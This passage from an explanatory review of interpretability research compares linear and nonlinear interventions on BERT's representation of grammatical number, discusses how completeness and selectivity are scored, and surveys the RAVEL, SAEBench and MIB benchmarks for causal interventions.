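In the original experiment on BERT's last layer, each method achieved these scores at the strength that gave it the highest reliability:

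| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replacement, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replacement, gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Replacement, gradient | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Replacement, gradient | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

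Increasing a method's strength generally made it more complete but less selective. For instance, the gradient methods could reach almost perfect completeness only by disturbing the distracting noun's number even more.

The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two removal methods came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT's earlier layers may represent number in a way that straight boundaries fit poorly. By the last layer, the information has to be linearly readable, because the output is computed almost directly from that layer. A method that can follow curved boundaries then has no advantage and does more damage to other properties.

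The published version takes its main results from Pythia-160M, a small language model from the open Pythia family. It also covers BERT, GPT-2 and two larger Pythia models, one with 6.9 billion parameters. It concludes that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones. Testing more models makes this result less likely to be specific to BERT, but the scores still cover the same two properties, each with only two values.

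### INLP and AlterRep

The comparison between INLP and AlterRep is the most informative because both use the same probes and delete the same directions. Their selectivity is similar, but AlterRep's completeness is three times as high, so INLP's low completeness is probably not because its probes missed the subject's number. AlterRep performed best at a strength of only α = 0.1, so it probably didn't succeed by overpowering information the probes had missed.

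Canby and colleagues think removal itself may be the problem. Replacing the subject's number is like changing "boy" to "boys" in the input, but no change to the input corresponds to removing number, because English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural. Removal therefore produces activations that may not match any sentence, much as zero can be an unnatural replacement value for a whole component.

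But the same argument casts doubt on the measurement. The judges were not trained on activations without a number, so their outputs for such activations may be arbitrary. A low completeness score could therefore result from a failure of the judge. Canby and colleagues also raise this possibility, but they attribute the low scores to the idea of removing a property rather than to any particular method.

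The 50% target also makes it harder for a removal to score well. A probe usually computes a number that is zero at its boundary, then converts it into a probability with an S-shaped curve. A value of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Completeness is then 0.88 for a replacement aimed at that side, but only 0.24 for a removal, because the probability is 38 percentage points from the target. A removal therefore has to land almost exactly on the boundary, while a replacement can land anywhere far enough beyond it. AlterRep's perfect completeness with such a small α suggests that the judge's probability gets close to 0% or 100% a very short distance from the boundary, which would leave removal little room for error.

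A removal can erase all information about a property from the judge's answers and still score zero for completeness. Suppose that afterwards the judge gives "plural" a probability of 100% for half of the singular subjects and half of the plural ones, and 0% for the others. Its answers are then unrelated to the original number, but every probability is 50 percentage points from the target of 50%, so completeness is zero if each activation is scored separately.

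Another possible target is the frequency of singular and plural subjects in the data, where 69.8% are singular. Canby and colleagues reject this target because neither BERT nor the judge is trained after the intervention, so there is no reason to expect either to revert to those frequencies. The objection is fair, but it also gives no reason to expect exactly 50%.

Some of the weakness may be specific to INLP. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) studied amnesic probing, in which a researcher removes a property and observes how the model's behaviour changes. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, they report that two alternatives to INLP remove information in a more targeted way. Mean projection deletes the direction between the average activations of two classes. LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents linear probes from recovering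 the property.

Better targeting alone would hardly change INLP's position in the table, because its selectivity is already high. With perfect selectivity and the same completeness, its reliability would rise only from 0.46 to 0.50. A more targeted method might still do better if researchers could apply it more strongly without damaging other properties.

### Probes as judges

Probes can also be unreliable judges of interventions learned from other probes. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise a task whatever the model's activations contain, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. A linear probe is less prone to this but misses information that the model stores nonlinearly. The main tests used probes with hidden layers as judges. When Canby and colleagues repeated the scoring with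 linear probes, INLP and RLACE scored as more complete but less selective, and the overall order of the methods stayed much the same.

Two kinds of probe can agree and both be wrong. A gradient method searches for a change that alters one probe's prediction, and the same change may alter the prediction of another probe trained on similar data. Completeness would then be high even if BERT still represented the original number.

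The selectivity score also covers only the distracting noun's number, so an intervention could alter the verb's tense or meaning and still score 1. Conversely, some loss of selectivity may be unavoidable if BERT uses overlapping directions to represent the grammatical number of different nouns.

Canby and colleagues therefore also fed the altered last-layer activations into BERT's output stage and checked which verb form it gave a higher probability. With AlterRep, at most strengths, BERT switched to the wrong form in almost every sentence. The gradient methods could cause as many errors, but only at strengths above those at which they were most reliable. These errors are better evidence that AlterRep changes something BERT uses than a judge classifier's output is. But at the last layer, AlterRep may be changing the number of the verb that BERT is about to produce, instead of a separate record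 of the subject's number.

In general, more complete and reliable interventions had larger effects on behaviour. But effect size isn't a fair way to compare removal with replacement. If BERT depended entirely on the subject's number, perfect removal would reduce its accuracy from about 99% to chance, which is 50%. Perfect replacement would reduce it to zero, because BERT would predict the wrong form every time.

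### Scoring an intervention by the model's own answers

Other benchmarks score an intervention by the model's next words instead of using judges. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether researchers can change one fact about a city, person or object without changing others. Given "Paris is in the continent of", Llama2-7B should answer "Europe". The researcher replaces the part of the activations thought to represent the continent with its value when the model processes "Tokyo is a large city". If the swap works, the answer becomes "Asia". After the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

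The benchmark has two scores and their average:

Cause = share of prompts about the target fact where the answer changes as intended

Isolation = share of prompts about other facts where the answer stays the same

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

Cause and Isolation correspond to completeness and selectivity, but an ordinary average treats extremes differently from a harmonic mean. An intervention that changes nothing gets a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 1, so it averages 0.5. An intervention that turns every fact about Paris into a fact about Tokyo also averages 0.5, with a Cause of 1 and an Isolation of 0. Reporting Cause and Isolation separately therefore makes the scores easier to interpret.

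Perfect isolation may also be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, so if an intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe, the model's answers become inconsistent. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may not represent two attributes separately, and treat evidence of this as a finding about the model.

A version of distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. DAS swaps values along learned directions, like the swaps that Grant and colleagues trained. This version also trains the directions to leave other answers unchanged, so its training objective matches what the benchmark measures, although the test uses cities or prompts that were absent from training.

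All of RAVEL's interventions replace a property, so its results can't show whether replacing is better than removing. One of the methods it tests finds directions in almost the same way as RLACE, by searching for the part of the activations whose deletion would hurt a linear probe most. But RAVEL then swaps in that part from another input instead of deleting it. AlterRep also replaces properties, but it constructs the new value instead of copying one that the model produced for a real sentence.

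*SAEBench* (2025) applies the same test to sparse autoencoders. It learns which of an autoencoder's features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", decodes the result and lets the model continue. This tests a set of features that may jointly represent a country or language, and researchers don't have to interpret any of them.

### Testing a proposed variable in a causal model

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for language models that includes a test of more abstract variables. A researcher writes down a simple causal model of how the network might solve a task, then identifies the part of the network's activations that is supposed to represent one of the model's variables. The benchmark replaces that part with its values from a run on another input and checks whether the answer changes as the causal model predicts.

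For example, one task is a multiple-choice question about the colour of a box, where the correct answer is D, the fourth option. Suppose a second version of the question labels its options P, Q, R and S, and the correct answer is Q, the second option. The model should now answer "B" if the copied part represents the answer's position, or "Q" if it represents the letter. An intervention that merely disrupted the original answer would match neither prediction.

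The benchmark covers four tasks, and DAS gave the best results here too. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. This is evidence against using autoencoders to locate these particular variables, but the comparison favours DAS because it receives examples of the variable and the desired answers during training, while autoencoders have to find features without them.

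Mueller and colleagues use values from other inputs so that each component takes only values it would really have on some input. Canby and colleagues object to removal on similar grounds. But the benchmark doesn't independently confirm that replacement works better, because Mueller and colleagues give this argument as a reason for their design, not as a result.

There is more agreement about nonlinear methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on *MIB*, reports that methods using nonlinear functions during training brought substantial improvements in locating causal variables. Nonlinear interventions also did better in the subject and verb experiments, although the tasks and scores are different.

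More flexible swapping methods have a problem similar to that of flexible probes. A method trained to make swaps produce the predicted answers might learn to control the model through a pathway that natural inputs don't activate, as in the small network that Grant and colleagues built. Success on new examples would show that the method generalises, but not that the model normally computes its answer this way. One useful check would be to train the same method on a network with random weights. If it also produced the predicted answers there, its success on the trained model would be weak evidence about what that model had learned.
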